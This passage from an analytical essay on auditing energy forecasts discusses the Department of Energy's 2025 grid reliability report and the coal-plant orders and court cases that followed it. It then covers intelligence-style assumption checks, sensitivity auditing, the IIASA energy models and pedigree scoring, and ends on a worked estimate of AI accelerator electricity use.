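| Only very mature projects will be built | Yes | No |
| New data centers will add 50 GW | Yes | No |
| New data center load must be served | No | No |
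| The United States must win an AI race | No, but the summary gives it as a reason | No |
| Keeping old plants open is better than the alternatives | No | No |

The alternatives in the last row include new transmission lines between regions, more batteries, and contracts under which data centers use less power at peak times. The department names a low cost of living as one of its goals, but it doesn't estimate the cost of these options or of its own.

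### Objections and replies

On August 6, 2025, three clean-energy groups, the American Council on Renewable Energy (ACORE), Advanced Energy United and the American Clean Power Association, formally asked the department to reconsider. In ACORE's *Request for Rehearing of the Clean Energy Organizations* (2025), they argue that the "report" is really a federal rule and that the department issued it without inviting public comment. They add that the report shows no emergency, since the department itself judged most regions relatively reliable today. The groups have a stake in the outcome, and they explain in the filing that their members would lose business if old plants stayed open.

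Much of their criticism concerns the inputs. Advanced Energy United's *DOE's Resource Adequacy Report* contrasts the 209 GW of new capacity with nearly 2,000 GW of projects waiting for permission to connect to the grid. That comparison is weaker than it looks because a place in the queue is only an application. Anyone who discounts speculative data centers should also discount speculative solar farms.

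GridLab, a nonprofit that gives technical advice on power grids, compared the department's inputs more carefully with June 2025 data from the EIA. The EIA data show 52 GW of closures, against the department's 104 GW, and 53 GW of new batteries, against its 31 GW. They also show 35 GW of new gas plants, while the department has 22 GW of new firm capacity. Total additions are about the same, at 200 GW in the EIA data and 209 GW in the department's, so this part of the dispute is about which plants get built. GridLab overstates one point when it writes that the department assumed no new plants after 2026, because the appendix uses the word "minimal".

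The department has a good answer on closures. It took its figures from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, and reports that they closely match another federal projection. More importantly, the critics' figure of 52 GW lies between the department's two main cases, which assume no closures and 104 GW of closures. The result should therefore fall between 270 and 818 hours, and even 270 is more than 30 times the current level. The objection that the department left out new plants is more damaging, because none of its realistic cases includes more of them. The 270-hour result also counts against the department, because it means that in the department's own model, keeping every plant open would still leave the grid far outside its reliability limits.

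Critics mostly conceded the load figure. GridLab called it "very aggressive" but not necessarily unreasonable. It did fault the department for ignoring flexibility, citing a Duke University study which found that the grid could take on 100 GW of large new loads with little trouble if those loads could cut back when asked. The department's number may even be low for PJM, a large grid region. Behr (2025), in *DOE plays out worst-case scenarios for US grid*, quotes PJM's chief executive as forecasting 30 GW of data-center growth there by 2030, while the department's model has about 15 GW. Behr also reports that industry leaders at a federal conference that June wanted to "keep what we have" until they knew how big the AI boom would be, so keeping old plants for a while was not just the administration's political preference.

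Kent Chandler, a former chairman of Kentucky's utility regulator, objected to the department concluding so much from so few cases. He calls the assumptions "near-extreme" and the result an interesting scenario in the R Street Institute's *Clean energy groups challenge DOE grid reliability report*. He adds in the institute's *Clean Energy Groups Seek Rehearing on DOE Resource Adequacy Report* that such a study can't show that every plant must stay open "at all cost". He points out that most studies of this kind run several scenarios and rank how probable they are.

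Only Advanced Energy United directly challenged the hidden premise. It noted the department's admission that planners would not let load growth endanger the grid, and argued that demand beyond supply is a lost economic opportunity rather than a reliability risk. This is the right distinction, but "lost economic opportunity" is also a value judgment. Someone who thinks falling behind in AI would endanger the country will not accept that a delayed data center is only an economic loss. The two sides disagree about how much the country loses when a data center goes without power, and neither tried to estimate that loss.

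The department's best defense is that closing a plant too early is harder to correct than keeping it too long. An owner who has dismantled a coal plant cannot easily reopen it, but one who keeps it for another two years can still close it later. New supply is also slow to arrive. According to the fact sheet, a data center takes 18 months to build, and the power plants to supply it take more than three times as long. If a shortage would be several times as bad as an idle plant, it makes sense to keep more plants than the central forecast requires. But the department would have to state how many times as bad, and weigh that against the cost of keeping the plants open. Advanced Energy United cites an estimate by the consultancy Grid Strategies that keeping fossil-fuel plants past their planned retirement would cost consumers more than $3 billion a year, and nearly $6 billion if other owners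 moved up their closure dates in the hope of being paid to stay open.

### From the report to the coal plants

The department first intervened before the report came out. On May 23, 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, it ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. It renewed the order on August 20, this time quoting the report's statement that the grid will be "unable to meet projected demand" from manufacturing and AI data centers. The secretary wanted to keep homes and businesses from losing power. The projected shortfall would cause such outages only if the new load connected before there was enough power for it, and according to the report, grid operators would probably not allow that.

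The report was only one of several pieces of evidence. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) also relies on NERC's warning of elevated risk in the Midwest that summer and on a survey projecting a regional shortfall that grows from 1.4 GW in 2027 to 8.2 GW in 2030. MISO had issued alerts on more than 40 of 69 summer days. This evidence supports an order about Michigan better than the report does, since the report's model shows no lost load in the Midwest under the current system.

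Opponents argued that a shortage years away is not an emergency. The department replied that the statute does not contain the word "imminent", and that a new plant can take years to build, so a secretary who had to wait for an imminent blackout could do little to prevent it.

The headline became simpler each time it was repeated. The report attributes the hundredfold increase to retirements plus load growth. In May 2026, when the department ordered for the fifth time that Campbell stay open, it warned that outages could increase 100 times "if the U.S. continues to take reliable power offline" (Electric Energy Online, 2026). The warning left out load growth, although the department's model had shown a more than thirtyfold increase without any closures.

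By August 1, 2025, the Interior Department had already cited the report in an order on which energy projects to favor. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's official advocate for utility customers, also asked for a rehearing, warning of "needless excess costs" in *OPC seeks rehearing of Department of Energy report on electric reliability*. Meanwhile, the emergency orders spread to plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado, which the law firm Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists alongside Campbell.

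Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026) draws on the owner's financial filings to put Campbell's extra running costs at more than $248 million by June 2026, or $642,000 a day. Earthjustice, which represented some of the challengers in court, maintains that nobody needed the plant's electricity at any point that year. The department points out that Campbell ran at 61% of capacity in June 2025, during a heat wave. That shows the plant was useful, but not that there would have been blackouts without it, because other plants might have filled the gap at a higher price.

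In May 2026, judges on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., questioned both sides in the challenge to the first Campbell order about what counts as an energy emergency (Rives 2026). On September 11 they ruled 3–0 against the department, the first defeat for these orders (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The court found that the department had defined an emergency too broadly, in a way that "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (quoted in Howland 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). According to Earthjustice, the court left planning for long-term demand growth to states and grid operators. States and grid operators would also decide whether a new data center gets connected.

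In December, the court rejected the department's attempt to have the decision overturned (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*, December 8).

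## Listing and challenging the assumptions: techniques from intelligence analysis

A single auditor working backward from a recommendation, as with the Department of Energy's report, will probably miss any premise the auditor shares with the forecasters, because it looks like a plain fact to both. Intelligence analysts have the same problem. They have to estimate what foreign governments will do from incomplete and sometimes deliberately misleading information, and they can go badly wrong by relying on a premise that nobody in the office thought to question. Over several decades, intelligence agencies have developed exercises for finding such premises, called structured analytic techniques.

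### Why intelligence agencies began writing assumptions down

Much of the thinking behind these techniques goes back to Richards Heuer, who wrote articles on the psychology of judgment for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) counted the limits of the human mind among the most serious obstacles to accurate analysis. People are not conscious of most of their mental processing, so an analyst cannot find hidden assumptions just by resolving to be objective.

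Doug MacEachin, a senior CIA manager, insisted that analysts spell out their assumptions in writing. Many CIA analysts disliked academic vocabulary, so he called the key variables "drivers" and the assumptions about them "linchpins". The introduction to Heuer's book, which *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023) reproduces, describes this method, "linchpin analysis".

Such methods were mostly optional until the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. A commission that investigated the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons concluded that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions", as quoted by RAND. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring analysts to use structured techniques, according to Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. The standard short guide, the CIA's *A Tradecraft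 Primer* (2009), justifies them much as Heuer did, citing the difficulty of the subject matter and the limits of the mind. Heuer and Randolph Pherson also wrote a longer textbook. People in other fields are now adapting the techniques, according to *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021).

### The key assumptions check

The technique closest to an assumption audit is the key assumptions check, in which analysts write down and challenge every premise behind a judgment. *RT Handbook v6*, a US Army manual for "red teams" (groups that challenge their own side's plans), gives four steps:

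1. Write down the current judgment where everyone can see it.
2. List all the premises, stated and unstated, that have to be true for the judgment to hold.
3. Challenge each one by asking why it "must" be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
4. Cut the list down to the premises that the judgment cannot do without, and consider what circumstances or information would undermine each.

A key assumptions check takes an hour or two and works best at the start of a project, though analysts can repeat it before they settle on a conclusion. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* recommends including outsiders and sorting the premises into supported, uncertain and unsupported.

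The handbook suggests questions for the third step, such as how confident the group is in a premise and why, and whether the premise used to be true but is less so now. The last question might have helped the planners in the Pacific Northwest before their assumption of 7% growth proved wrong. For long plans, the handbook has red teams count how many of the plan's tasks rely on each assumption. An auditor can likewise count how many of a long report's recommendations rely on each premise, and start with the premise that supports the most.

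These questions work badly on normative premises. A group that asks how confident it is that load will grow by 50 GW can look for evidence, but no measurement can settle whether the country ought to serve that load. The standard method leaves such premises out on purpose. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) divides questions into fact, judgment and preference, and states that questions of preference "rarely intrude on the substantive world of intelligence analysis" and so need no method. That is reasonable for an analyst who estimates whether another country is building a missile and leaves the response to elected officials, which is the division of labor that Jeffrey wanted for scientists. But policy forecasts often come with a recommendation, which depends partly on somebody's preferences.

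The Army handbook does include the missing question, but almost 30 pages later, in a checklist for critiquing other people's arguments. The checklist has red teams look for value conflicts, loaded language and "prescriptive assumptions", meaning statements about how things should be.

An assumption audit should therefore add a fifth step, marking each premise as empirical or normative. A simple test is whether two people who agreed on all the facts, including future ones, could still disagree about the premise. If they could, it is at least partly normative, and the group should ask who would reject it, who would be worse off if it were adopted, and whether the recommendation would survive without it. Outsiders matter most at this step. A group of utility engineers may all believe that utilities should serve every customer who asks, so it helps to invite someone who represents the people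 paying the bills.

### Ten premises behind one sentence

A group might apply the technique to the sentence "The country must add 50 GW for AI by 2030", said about the United States. The first step, writing the judgment down, is already difficult because the wording is ambiguous. "Add 50 GW" could mean the load that data centers will draw or the maximum output of new plants, which differ because 50 GW of solar panels supply nothing at night. "For AI" is also unclear, because the Department of Energy's 50 GW covered all new data centers, including those that do other work. The group might settle on "The United States should build enough power plants by the end of 2030 to serve 50 GW of new load from AI data centers."

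The Defense Intelligence Agency's primer warns against questions that presuppose an answer, such as "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" A group that starts from "How can the country add 50 GW for AI by 2030?" makes the same mistake and will probably spend its two-hour session on permits and gas turbines rather than on whether the country should add the 50 GW.

After writing down the judgment, the group could produce a list like this one. The evidence comes from the sources already discussed, and another group might sort some premises differently.

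| | Premise | Kind | Standing | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data centers will want far more power in 2030 than they use now | Empirical | Supported: even the lowest estimate that the Department of Energy collected was about 35 GW of growth | Load stops growing and developers cancel projects |
| 2 | AI will account for about 50 GW of the growth | Empirical | Doubtful: the estimates run from 35 to 108 GW and include other kinds of data center | By 2028, AI data centers draw far more or far less than a path to 50 GW implies |
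| 3 | The existing grid cannot serve the new load | Empirical | Doubtful: a Duke University study found room for 100 GW if large customers cut back when asked | Data centers agree by contract to cut back at peak hours |
| 4 | Builders can finish the plants by 2030 | Empirical | Doubtful: a gas plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build | Too few plants have financing in 2027 |
| 5 | AI companies will go abroad if the power is late | Empirical | Unsupported: the speaker offers no evidence | Companies wait for American power instead |
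| 6 | Data centers should not get their power at the expense of existing customers | Normative | Supported: hardly anyone would black out homes to run AI | A use of AI so urgent that people would accept rationing |
| 7 | The country ought to serve all the load that AI companies ask for | Normative | Unsupported: the speaker gives no reason | A cost that its supporters would refuse to pay |
| 8 | Building too little is worse than building too much | Normative | Doubtful: plants are slow to build, but customers may pay for idle ones | Learning that a delayed data center costs the public little |
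| 9 | Other electricity customers may fairly share the cost | Normative | Unsupported: the speaker gives no reason | A fair way to charge developers the full cost |
| 10 | What AI does with the power will be worth the money and the pollution | Mixed | Unsupported | Depends on how the group splits it |

For a normative premise, "supported" means that somebody has given good reasons for it and few people reject it. A normative premise can therefore be more secure than an empirical one. Premise 6, which almost nobody disputes, is more secure than premise 5, a factual claim with no support. Evidence is still relevant to normative premises, as the California blackouts were to the value of spare capacity, so the last column has entries for them too.

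The group has to split premise 10 into two parts before assessing it. "AI will raise the country's output by a certain amount" is empirical, and "that much extra output justifies the bills and the pollution" is normative. Some premises that look purely empirical also need splitting. Whether the grid "cannot serve" the load in premise 3 depends on how much shortage counts as failure. A stricter or looser limit than the Department of Energy's would give a different answer from the same simulation.

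In the fourth step, the auditor keeps only the premises the judgment needs, and these depend on why someone accepts the judgment. A person who thinks utilities must serve everyone who asks needs premise 7 but can drop premise 5. A person who mainly wants to keep the AI industry in the country needs premise 5 but only a weaker version of premise 7, since the industry might stay even if some of its requests go unmet. If both sign the same report, it may have no single set of load-bearing premises, and the auditor should write out both arguments.

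The reply "The country needs no new plants for AI" deserves the same treatment. The sceptic may be assuming that developers are filing the same request with several utilities, or that AI will get cheaper to run faster than people find new uses for it. Both assumptions are empirical, and neither is obviously true. Like the sceptic in Eastmark, this one may also rely on the opposites of premises 7 and 8, which need as much defense as the premises themselves.

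### Premortems, advocates and rival teams

Other structured techniques can reveal premises that a group misses when it tries to list them. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem for people who have just agreed on a plan and may be too confident in it. In the Army handbook's version, members of a red team imagine that the plan has been a total, embarrassing failure. Each spends several minutes alone writing down possible reasons, so that nobody's idea gets lost in the discussion. The group then collects everyone's reasons in turn, revises the plan, and returns to the list periodically. The meeting should last no more than 30 minutes.

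An ordinary premortem on the 50 GW sentence will mostly turn up empirical failures, such as late turbines or a collapse in demand for AI. To find value judgments, an auditor can instead ask the group to imagine that the forecast was exactly right, the plants opened on time and the data centers are running at full power, yet by 2035 most people regret building them. The explanations will then be about who paid, who breathed the smoke or what the AI was for, and each points to a normative premise.

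In devil's advocacy, one person argues against the group's view whether or not they believe the argument. *Smart savvy insightful analytic tradecraft to enable homeland security* traces the practice to 1587, when the Vatican appointed an official to argue against candidates for sainthood. Whether somebody deserves to be a saint is partly a question of value, so the technique has never been confined to facts. Its weakness is that everyone knows the advocate is playing a part. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, cites academic research finding that an advocate does not necessarily make a group reconsider and sometimes leaves it more confident in its original view. An auditor who wants premise 7 challenged would do better to find someone who actually thinks the country should not serve all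 the load.

In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups build the strongest case for opposite conclusions. If each team picks its own data, they will argue mostly about the data. To expose a normative premise, the auditor should give both teams the same forecast. In Eastmark, both would have to accept that load will reach 17 GW in 2032, and one would argue for building 5 GW of plants and the other against. Whatever they still disagree about is either a normative premise or an empirical one that the forecast left out, such as the price of the plants. The auditor should also report whether the teams believed what they argued. Artner and colleagues complained that a CIA paper based on such an exercise never made this clear.

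Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, by contrast, compares only factual explanations. Analysts draw a table with rival explanations across the top and pieces of evidence down the side, then rate how well each piece fits each explanation, from −2 for highly inconsistent to +2 for highly consistent. They add up only the negative ratings and favor the explanation with the least evidence against it. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows that this can produce odd results. An explanation that strongly fits four pieces of evidence and strongly conflicts with a fifth scores −2, so it ranks below one that has almost nothing to do with any of the evidence but mildly conflicts with one piece, which scores −1.

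A normative premise would do even better, because no measurement of load is inconsistent with "the country ought to serve all the load". It would score zero and beat any factual claim with a single piece of evidence against it. Auditors should therefore keep normative premises out of the table. The table is better suited to a question like why data-center developers are asking for so much power. Possible explanations include real demand, duplicate requests and speculators holding a place in line, and evidence such as large deposits or chip orders fits some of these much better than others.

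### How often analysts use the techniques

Artner and colleagues looked for structured techniques in three small sets of intelligence documents and found them in 18 of 63. These were 6 of 29 CIA assessments posted during two weeks of July 2014, 8 of 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency documents from 2013, and 4 of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies. Analysts may have used techniques without mentioning them, but the researchers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, because almost all of those assessments described their research design.

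Only one of the 63 documents was visibly organized around a key assumptions check. Its analysts identified four assumptions beneath a widely shared judgment and gave the evidence for and against each. They considered what would follow if an assumption was wrong, and whether it had once been true but no longer was. An appendix recorded how confident they were in each assumption, how much the conclusion depended on it, and who dissented. This was close to a full assumption audit, but it lacked the normative step.

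The documents that used structured techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. The others tended to predict a single outcome in which current trends continued, and the CIA assessments among them did not state or question the assumptions behind it. This is weak evidence that the techniques caused the difference, because analysts with more time or a more open-ended subject may be more likely both to use a technique and to consider several outcomes. Artner and colleagues also found that some key assumptions remained unclear even in documents that used a technique. Many of the National Intelligence Council's papers listed their key assumptions at the start but offered no alternative hypotheses, much as the Department of Energy listed 50 GW of data-center growth and tested no other figure.

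### Whether the techniques improve judgment

Heuer and Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if it is designed to counter a proven error in human thinking and appears to succeed. Others wanted experiments, and most experiments have tested analysis of competing hypotheses. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) found that the technique reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, but only among participants without a professional background in intelligence.

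In a later experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four invented tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe, so the problem had a correct answer. If the traits are independent, the most likely tribe has a probability of about 46%, although it makes up only 30% of the population. The researchers randomly assigned the analysts either to learn and use analysis of competing hypotheses or to work however they liked.

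Mandel and colleagues found that analysts who used the technique were better at judging which clues were useful, but that analysts who didn't use it were slightly more accurate overall. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written work. Those trained in the technique had skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments more inconsistent and less accurate. Both papers report on one experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence, but other studies reached similar conclusions. Martha Whitesmith found that the technique reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave participants evidence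 of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and also found no advantage.

In a 2017 review of 12 core techniques, however, Coulthart concluded that analysis of competing hypotheses was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues call this conclusion unwarranted, because the earlier studies were small, often lacked proper control groups and almost never measured accuracy. Whitesmith replies that many published studies of these biases had fewer than 50 participants, and that this does not by itself mean they had too little statistical power. Even so, the critics have the stronger evidence.

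None of these experiments tested the key assumptions check. They also used problems with a right answer, and premise 7 cannot be checked against one. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a group would notice that premise. They do show that a sensible-looking procedure may fail to improve judgment, and that people may not follow its steps.

The psychologists Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made two broader criticisms in 2018, and both apply to assumption audits. They argued first that the techniques push against bias in only one direction, so an analyst who keeps hearing warnings about overconfidence may become underconfident. Similarly, an auditor who challenges every premise of fast-growth forecasts and none of the sceptics' premises will end up biased toward slow growth. They also argued that nobody had checked whether breaking a problem into many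 small judgments makes the result more or less reliable. An auditor can easily check this by having two groups sort the same premises separately. If one group marks premise 3 as supported and the other marks it as unsupported, the label is better evidence about the group than about the grid.

Kristian Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, makes the best case for the techniques that doesn't rely on gains in accuracy. Gustafson argues that they mainly make reasoning more transparent and easier to defend, and leave a record that reviewers can compare with later events. This suits the audit of a public forecast well, since the auditor's job is to show readers what the conclusion rests on. The premises still need careful sorting, because a neat table of badly judged premises could mislead readers more than no table.

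Two statistical corrections did improve accuracy in the British experiment, together cutting the average error by 61%. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, for example by making them add up to 100%, and then averaged them across analysts. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes combining numerical forecasting with the established techniques.

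An audit group could do this for premises 1 to 5 by having each member separately write down a probability and then averaging the answers. Averaging doesn't suit premise 8, which is normative. Suppose half the group thinks a shortage is four times as bad as an equal surplus and the other half thinks the reverse. A compromise ratio of 1:1 would match nobody's view. With the bell curve used earlier, it would also produce a plan for 50 GW, when one half wanted 63 GW and the other 37 GW. For a normative premise, the group should report both views and the plan that follows from each.

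## Checking a model's inputs: sensitivity auditing and pedigree scoring

A key assumptions check suits a judgment simple enough to write on a whiteboard. Many energy forecasts come from computer models, though, and most of a model's premises are numbers that somebody typed in, perhaps years ago. A large model can have thousands of them, too many to debate in a two-hour meeting. Modelers have methods for finding out which numbers matter, and some have extended these methods to the value judgments behind the numbers.

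In an uncertainty analysis, modelers give each uncertain input a range, run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and see how widely the results spread. A sensitivity analysis then identifies the inputs that cause most of the spread. Both cover only the inputs that the modelers chose to vary. The Department of Energy, for instance, called its set of cases a sensitivity analysis but gave every 2030 case the same load. Sensitivity auditing also examines the choices around the calculation, such as what the model is for and what it leaves out. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, argue that a technical sensitivity analysis is not enough once a model enters public debate.

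### Seven rules for auditors

Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues set out sensitivity auditing as seven rules in *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012). The title comes from a novel by Alessandro Manzoni in which a priest tries to confuse a young man with Latin. Saltelli and colleagues think people sometimes use mathematical models the same way. The table gives the rules in their later wording. Most of the failures in the table come from *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022), which applied the rules to six cases, including the PISA school tests and a plan for feeding the world in 2050.

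| Rule | What the auditor asks | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics | Does the model clarify the issue, or would a simpler one do? | Health economists run elaborate simulations when simpler ones are available |
| 2. Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude | What did the modelers take for granted or leave out? | PISA assumes that one international standard suits every country's schools |
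| 3. Detect garbage in, garbage out | Did anyone shrink or inflate the uncertainty of the inputs? | The food plan saves exactly 438 million hectares of farmland, although the current total is uncertain by about 1,000 million |
| 4. Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Did the modelers test their weak points before publishing? | The economist Nicholas Stern turned to a sensitivity analysis of his climate-cost estimates after critics had attacked them |
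| 5. Aim for transparency | Can outsiders inspect the model and rerun it? | European officials compared childhood-obesity policies with a privately owned model that the public could not examine |
| 6. Do the right sums, not just the sums right | Does the model address the question that matters, and to whom? | PISA treats education only as a means to economic growth |
| 7. Perform thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses | Did the modelers vary all the doubtful inputs together? | Most studies of diet and disease vary one input at a time |

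The rules overlap, and the discussion paper *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) concedes that not all of them apply to every model. Rule 3 covers exaggerated as well as understated uncertainty. Saltelli and colleagues cite the tobacco companies, which exaggerated the uncertainty about smoking's effects on health. Someone who calls AI's future power use "unknowable" to stop a power plant should have to show that the uncertainty is that large.

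### Hunting for assumptions

A Dutch study of power lines shows that a search for assumptions may have to go back to the question a study was asked to answer. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands reported a fairly consistent association between living near overhead lines and childhood leukemia. The government then asked its public health institute how large the risk would be if the association were causal. The institute calculated that, on that assumption, power lines would add 0.4 to 0.5 cases a year to a national total of about 110.

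Other researchers later found 35 assumptions in the calculation, some of which the institute had not stated. They brought together experts, including some from the institute, to complete the list and rank the assumptions by likely influence on the result. The top-ranked assumption was that the association was causal, which was part of the government's question. According to Saltelli and colleagues, the most influential assumptions also tended to have the weakest support, and the most troublesome were already in the figures the institute had taken from epidemiologists.

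An auditor who reads only the model's documentation will miss assumptions like these. The Department of Energy's figure of 50 GW of data-center growth was likewise a median of other people's studies, each based on its own judgment about which applications to count. Someone can also drop the "if", as happened in Eastmark, by shortening the result to "power lines add half a case a year".

Saltelli and colleagues illustrate rule 6 with Yucca Mountain, the proposed U.S. nuclear waste repository. Its safety model had 286 submodels and assumed that between 0.02 and 1 millimeter of water a year would seep down through the rock. Then researchers found chlorine from atomic bomb tests at the repository's depth, which implied a flow of around three meters a year. The modelers had treated the rock as uniform when it was full of cracks. No sensitivity analysis within the original range could have revealed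 the error. But this is an odd example of doing the wrong sums, because the modelers asked a good question, how fast water would reach the waste, and misunderstood the rock.

Lo Piano and colleagues describe a criticism of models of how people and rivers affect each other. Critics said the modellers ask "What is the most likely future?" when they should ask what future people want and how the results of each policy would compare with it. Eastmark's planners also asked only the first question.

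### The energy model that returned its inputs

In the 1970s the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research center near Vienna, spent seven years and about $6.5 million studying the world's energy future. More than 140 scientists from 20 countries took part. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), included detailed scenarios to 2030 from three linked computer models of energy demand, energy supply and the economy. Bill Keepin came to IIASA that year to work on the models and began to doubt them.

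In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, Keepin (1983) tried to reproduce the supply results with a hand calculator. He began with oil in a region consisting mainly of Western Europe, Japan and Australia. He took two assumptions from the model's inputs, the cost of each grade of oil and the ceiling on annual extraction. He used up the cheapest grade at the maximum rate, then moved on to the next, and added imports up to their ceiling. He solved no equations and ignored the effect of prices on demand, so he expected a rough resemblance at best, but the model's published results fell almost exactly on his curves. He found the same for gas, coal and uranium.

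The supply model searched for the cheapest way to meet a given demand. When demand is high and every cheap source has a ceiling, the cheapest plan is usually to run each source up to its ceiling, so the choice of ceilings determines the result. Keepin also checked the study's low-growth scenario, where sources should have had more room below their ceilings, and the match still held in almost all cases.

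The results were also fragile. Fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, played a large part in the scenarios because the modelers had given them a 2% cost advantage starting 25 years in the future. IIASA researchers nonetheless called several of their conclusions "robust", including one that implied the world must build a nuclear plant every few days for 50 years.

Keepin published the full critique as *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), and his colleague Brian Wynne wrote a companion article. The same journal then published a rebuttal, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios?* (1984). Defenders of the study objected that Keepin had judged only its quantitative part, and they saw the dispute as part of the old quarrel between supporters of "hard" energy, such as large nuclear plants, and "soft" energy, such as solar power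 and conservation. Keepin had said that he was judging only the scenarios and took no side on nuclear power. Neither objection affects his calculation, which anyone can repeat from the inputs in his appendices.

A model that returns its inputs can still be right if those inputs are right. Keepin objected that IIASA's inputs were arbitrary and that the models made them look like findings. Something similar happens in hydrology. Lo Piano and colleagues report that some global water models have dozens of inputs, yet a simple formula using only the area of irrigated land comes close to the models' estimates of how much water irrigation takes.

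Auditors can apply Keepin's approach to current AI forecasts by asking which inputs account for the headline range. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, project that the data centers of six companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, will use between 239 and 295 TWh in 2030, up from 118 TWh in 2024. They used a language model to analyze company reports, policy documents and news coverage, and combined the results with an energy model. But the range comes from three assumed rates of adding sites, 15%, 25% and 35%. It shows how the total changes with those rates, and has no probability attached. They call the highest rate "optimistic", which is a value judgment about whether more data centers would be good.

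### Scoring where a number came from

In 1990 the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed attaching more information to numbers that feed into policy, since a guessed 60% looks the same in print as a measured one. Their scheme, NUSAP, is named after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the average utilization of AI chips, the numeral might be 0.6, the unit a fraction of full power over a year, and the spread 0.5 to 0.8. The assessment is a short verdict such as "optimistic" or "conservative".

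A pedigree score rates how people arrived at a number. Funtowicz and Ravetz's scale for research gives the data behind the number 0 points for an expert guess, 1 for a calculation, 2 for an extrapolation, 3 for historical or field data and 4 for a review.

Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen adapted the idea to value judgments in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* (2005). Among their reasons for needing such a method, they cite Keepin and Wynne's complaint about "informal guesswork" at IIASA. They later presented the method in a journal article, *A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments* (2011). They rate how much room there was for values to influence an assumption. They do not claim to measure how far values did influence it, since even the analyst who made the assumption may not know.

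Participants list the assumptions in a calculation and rank them by influence on the result. They then discuss the most influential ones and score each on six criteria. The 2005 version used a scale from 0 to 2, but the Dutch environmental assessment agency, PBL, now recommends 0 to 4 in its *Goals and use*. A lower score means more room for value judgments.

| Criterion | Scores 4 if | Scores 0 if | Kind of judgment |
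|---|---|---|---|
| Situational limitations | Lack of time, data or money hardly affected the choice | The analyst would otherwise have assumed something totally different | Practical |
| Plausibility | The assumption is plausible | It is fictive or speculative | Epistemic (preferred approach to research) |
| Choice space | There were hardly any alternatives | There were plenty | Epistemic |
| Agreement among peers | Many other analysts would have assumed the same | Few would have | Disciplinary and epistemic |
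| Agreement among stakeholders | Many of the people affected would have assumed the same | Few would have | Socio-political |
| Analyst's views and interests | They hardly affect the choice | The choice is sensitive to them | Socio-political |

An assumption with low scores and a strong influence on the result is a weak link. Analysts can test it, replace it, or, if people have good reasons to disagree about it, run the calculation with several alternatives. PBL also asks them to publish the weak links with the results.

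Kloprogge and colleagues tested the method on two finished indicators from a Dutch environmental report. They listed 23 assumptions behind a projected change in the growing season and 24 behind projected deaths and hospital admissions from ozone. One weak link in the first list was the assumption that the length of the growing season was worth reporting, which any sensitivity analysis would have missed because it was not an input.

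### A worked example: AI accelerators

A forecaster wants to know how much electricity a country's AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models, will use in a year. The formula is:

energy = accelerators × power of each × utilization × 8,760 hours × facility overhead

Overhead is the building's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers, so an overhead of 1.3 means cooling and other equipment add 30%. With 5 million accelerators at 1 kilowatt each and a utilization of 0.6, the average draw is 3 GW. Over a year (8,760 hours), that is about 26 TWh, or about 34 TWh with overhead.

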